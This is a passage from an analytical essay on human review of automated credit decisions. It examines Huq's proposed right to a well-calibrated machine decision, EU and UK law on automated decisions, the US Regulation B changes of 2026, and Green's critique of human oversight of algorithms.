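Huq examines these and other grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all. One reason is that a person who can overrule a good machine may add more errors than they remove. Huq's main example is American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. The cases that persuade people that human review is needed, like Taylor's, are ones in which it helped. Huq thinks we should instead compare all the mistakes a system makes with review and without it.

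Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. The machine must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's common performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. "Well-calibrated" is therefore broader here than the sense in which equal scores carry equal risk. If a model leaves out a fact that matters, as the car buyer's does, Huq thinks the remedy should usually be to improve the model. Correcting one person's result leaves the fault in place for everyone else and may delay a proper repair.

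The proposal suits lending in some ways. Huq discusses only decisions by the state, but he chose them partly because they offer the strongest grounds for a right to a human decision. If those grounds don't justify such a right when a government takes away someone's liberty or income, they are unlikely to justify one when a bank refuses a car loan. A right to a sound model would also protect applicants who never complain.

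Its weakness is that it offers little to someone whom a good system has treated wrongly. Huq answers that a mistake does not by itself wrong anybody, since even criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But courts also hear appeals, and telling Taylor that the background checks were accurate on average would be a poor answer. Her complaint could also help the people who maintain the system find the fault. Huq accepts that individual reviews can be useful for this, but does not think they should be the main safeguard.

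Huq also holds that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. A machine could still estimate the probability of default, because that is a prediction. But people would have to decide whether the bank should forgive payments missed through illness, though they could decide this once, in a rule, and let the machine apply it.

An applicant would struggle to use the proposed right on her own. She can tell whether a person spoke to her, but she needs auditors or regulators to find out whether the bank's model is sound.

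## What the law asks of the human reviewer

In the European Union, a refused applicant can ask for a person to review her case. In the United States, the lender must give the applicant specific reasons for the refusal, but no employee has to read the file. Britain used to have the EU rule but recently loosened it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Even then, the applicant can demand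 human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 doesn't require a person to decide every loan. When one of the exceptions applies, the lender can automate the initial decision and have a person intervene if the applicant asks.

The word "solely" seems to offer lenders a way round even this, because a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and then claim that a person had decided. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerns a woman who failed to get a loan after the German credit bureau Schufa sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, Schufa disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not Schufa, made the decisions.

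The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. Schufa calculated that probability by automated means.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.
4. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

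The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how Schufa had calculated it.

The third step depends on how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score might not count as a decision at a bank that combines it with plenty of its own information and often lends to people with low scores.

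This test is better than asking whether an employee was present, but it is hard to apply. An underwriter who agrees with 97 per cent of the machine's refusals may be confirming them without reading them, or may have checked each one and found that the machine was usually right. A bank could encourage its underwriters to disagree more often to prove that they really decide, but the extra overrides can easily add more mistakes than they remove. Better evidence would be that the underwriters had information the machine lacked and that this information sometimes changed their decisions.

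Guidance that European data protection authorities issued in 2018 comes closer to this. It counts a person as involved only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. That covers three of the four parts of meaningful human control (authority, skill and information) but sets no minimum for the fourth, time. An employee who must confirm 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The German risk analysts would pass the test easily, but the front-desk advisers would fail it because they lack authority.

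The contract exception is also open to dispute. A bank could always pay someone to make the decision, so automating it is arguably never "necessary". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that the exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision. Banks would find it easier to justify automated refusals, though applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

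### Explaining a refusal

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to contest. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and another then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

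According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

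Suppose the bank tells the car buyer that without her two missed payments, her default probability would have been 8 per cent and it would have lent to her. She then knows which fact to dispute. But the explanation can cover only facts the model used, so she can't learn from it whether her illness would have made a difference, because the form had no place for it. The ruling also concerns how a firm used someone's data, so it probably doesn't require the bank to defend its 10 per cent cut-off or say whose losses it counted when setting it.

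### A review for the car buyer

Since 20 November 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive, has given borrowers in the EU a more direct right to human intervention. The right applies whenever a credit assessment "involves the use of automated processing". The consumer can obtain a clear explanation, give the lender her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about these rights. Because "involves" is broader than "solely", a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the machine's recommendation.

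However, a directive takes effect through national laws, and their wording can differ. Barling and Legler, in *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection*, read the German draft as it stood in 2025 as giving consumers the right to a human decision if automation results in a refusal, but not if it merely supports the credit check. A German applicant with a red light could then demand a review. An applicant whom an analyst refused after a yellow light could not, although the Directive's own wording seems to cover her.

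Suppose the car buyer lives in Munich and got a red light. The bank informs her of the refusal and her rights, and she asks for a review, explaining that she missed the payments because she was ill. The Directive bars lenders from using certain sensitive data, including health data, in a credit assessment. This rule protects people from lenders who would refuse them for being ill, but read strictly, it also stops a reviewer from counting an illness in someone's favour.

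She may be able to get round this by sending payslips to show that her income fell for three months and then recovered. Those are financial facts, which a reviewer could use to correct the prediction. The moral exception is harder to support with payslips, because the argument that nobody should be penalised twice for having been ill depends on the illness, and a drop in income could have had many other causes. Her right to put her point of view presumably lets her mention that she was ill, but it is unclear what the reviewer may then do about it. European law may therefore entitle her to a human reviewer but prevent that reviewer from considering her illness, which was her reason for wanting one.

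The Directive also limits how generous a reviewer can be. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The car buyer has a 12 per cent risk of default, so a reviewer could surely approve her. The reviewer could not, out of sympathy, approve someone who was more likely to default than to repay. Lenders must also carry out the assessment "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent excessive debt, and may not base it on credit history alone. Lawmakers have therefore partly settled whether a lender may leave the borrower's welfare out of its calculation, and underwriters do not have to settle it again for each file.

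Article 18, which contains these rules, does not specify how long a review should take or what information the reviewer needs beyond the original file. A bank could give the car buyer's case to someone who reads the same file and score. The experiments suggest that such a reviewer would add little, though one who phoned her might add a good deal.

The Directive is firmer about leniency once a borrower has fallen behind on a loan. Barling and Legler explain that before a lender takes action against a borrower in arrears, it must show that it has tried measures suited to her circumstances, such as a longer term, a lower interest rate or a pause in payments. The German draft gives borrowers a right to request such measures. If the car buyer got her loan and then fell ill again, she would have a legal claim to the kind of consideration she could only hope for when she applied. Lawmakers can therefore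 require at least some mercy, which weakens Huq's argument that mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act also requires the bank to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

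Article 14 describes meaningful human control in more detail than any other European rule. But it relies heavily on reviewers' awareness, and warning professionals about discrimination did not help in the European Commission's own experiment. It also doesn't require anyone to approve each loan, so a bank might comply by having a small team monitor thousands of automated decisions. That could work well if the team looked at error rates across groups.

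The Act covers fewer systems than the other two laws. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and many of the German traffic lights appear to work that way. The GDPR and the Directive cover these systems because both laws apply to automated processing of any kind. This matters because a system too simple to count as AI can still treat someone badly, as happened to the man with the severance payment.

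### The British compromise

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a refusal. It can generally do so if it tells the applicant about the decision, lets her respond and contest it, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

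The Act also puts the test of human control into statute, treating a decision as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

Under this law, an automated system makes the decision and a person hears any complaints about it. That is a fairly sensible arrangement for lending, though, like any appeals system, it does not help people who never complain.

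### Reasons without a reviewer

If the car buyer applies in the United States, Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule's ban on telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. But the lender need not explain how or why a fact counted against her. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the lender must give the principal reasons but no particular number of them.

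Her letter might therefore cite only past late payments. She would learn which fact hurt her application, but not how much it mattered or what would have changed the decision. She could dispute errors in her credit report, but it has none. She could also phone the bank and ask it to reconsider. It may agree, but Regulation B does not require it to give her a human reviewer.

This is less than she would get in Munich, but the lender must be able to give reasons for every refusal, even those that nobody contests. That discourages lenders from using facts they would be embarrassed to put in a letter.

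Until this year, federal rules offered another protection that did not depend on complaints. Under the "effects test", a neutral lending practice that harmed one group much more than another could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The lender that approved far fewer applicants in group B than in group A might have had to justify its score and show that no fairer one would have worked as well.

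The CFPB abolished the effects test in a rule that came into force on 21 July 2026. The regulation now reads, "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers. Lenders still may not use neutral criteria as deliberate stand-ins for race, sex or another protected characteristic. The rule did not change the duty to give reasons.

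An intent test works better for a prejudiced underwriter, whose emails or remarks might reveal a motive, than for a learned model. If nobody chose the pattern that works against group B, an applicant has no intent to prove. The CFPB has therefore removed the federal protection best suited to automated lending, at least for loans unrelated to housing, and has not required human review instead.

The change may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. The dispute is over whether Congress meant the statute to cover only intentional discrimination, as the CFPB holds. NCLC points out that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics,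 and that Congress modelled it on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted the effects test. In the blog's view, the statute lacks the usual language for an effects test, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

The disparate impact test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and it still applies under some state laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, so a car buyer there might still have a claim.

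Supervision has weakened too. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the OCC removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. People who test lending models had told Black and colleagues that such examinations kept their work going.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The title uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". It suggests more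 human involvement where decisions have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. But it creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank would not breach it by leaving the decision to refuse the car buyer entirely to a model.

Later that month, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said the framework ignored the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). But Regulation B already forbids lenders from refusing credit without giving specific reasons, and the framework does not change banks' legal obligations. The group makes a stronger case for independent audits of lending models, because a plausible reason in a letter does not show whether the refusal was fair.

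Phillip Basil of Better Markets also complained that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports him. According to the summary, boards "may" name accountable executives but are not required to. They may also set a limit on the AI risk they will accept, although another passage says that banks should not have to define one separately.

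### Whether people can do what the law asks

Better drafting will not help much if reviewers cannot do what these laws expect of them. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, as Article 22 does. Others require officials to keep their discretion or to be meaningfully involved. Green argues that reviewers cannot do the job under any of these policies, and that their presence makes flawed systems easier to adopt. Giving reviewers explanations of the machine's output has not solved the problem.

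Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that human oversight would work. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. At present, usually nobody asks whether the reviewers were effective until someone has been harmed.

Green is writing about governments, and a private bank has no voters to consult, but a banking supervisor could play much the same role. It could require a bank to run a trial before counting its underwriters as a safeguard, and to show that they correct more mistakes than they introduce for each group of applicants. The trials at working lenders show that this is practical.

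In May 2026, Alexander reported that executives at the Bank of England and Financial Stability Board considered a firm's overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Britain can already enforce that accountability because its Senior Managers Regime lets the financial regulator act against individual managers as well as firms. This puts responsibility on people who can change the model, but it works only if someone discovers the harm. It therefore needs the group-by-group testing that American regulators have just stopped requiring for most loans.

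Defenders of oversight can reply that much of the research tests people who see the same file as the machine and have little time to read it. The microloan evaluators who had more information and an explanation of the recommendation did improve on the algorithm, so a law could require those conditions as well as a human reviewer. The AI Act partly does this by requiring that reviewers have training and authority. It would need to go further, because a trained employee with authority can still have only 96 seconds to review a case.

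Green's objection is also weaker against a right of appeal than against routine review, because on appeal the applicant points out what she thinks is wrong. The reviewer may then only have to check a fact, such as her income on a payslip, and evidence that people are poor at correcting risk scores does not show that they are poor at this.

Even bad reviewers may be better than none. In Michigan's benefit fraud cases, accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones. Green could reply that a system with so many errors should never have been in use, and that adding reviewers would only have helped the state keep using it. That seems right about Michigan, but it is less persuasive for a bank whose model is mostly sound and whose mistakes come from facts left off the form.

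The American changes of 2026 suggest another reply. Institutional oversight depends on institutions being willing to do it. Within six months of proposing the change, a federal agency removed a test that had been in Regulation B since 1977. Legislators can also repeal an applicant's right to a human review, but while the right exists, she can use it without waiting for a regulator to look into her bank.
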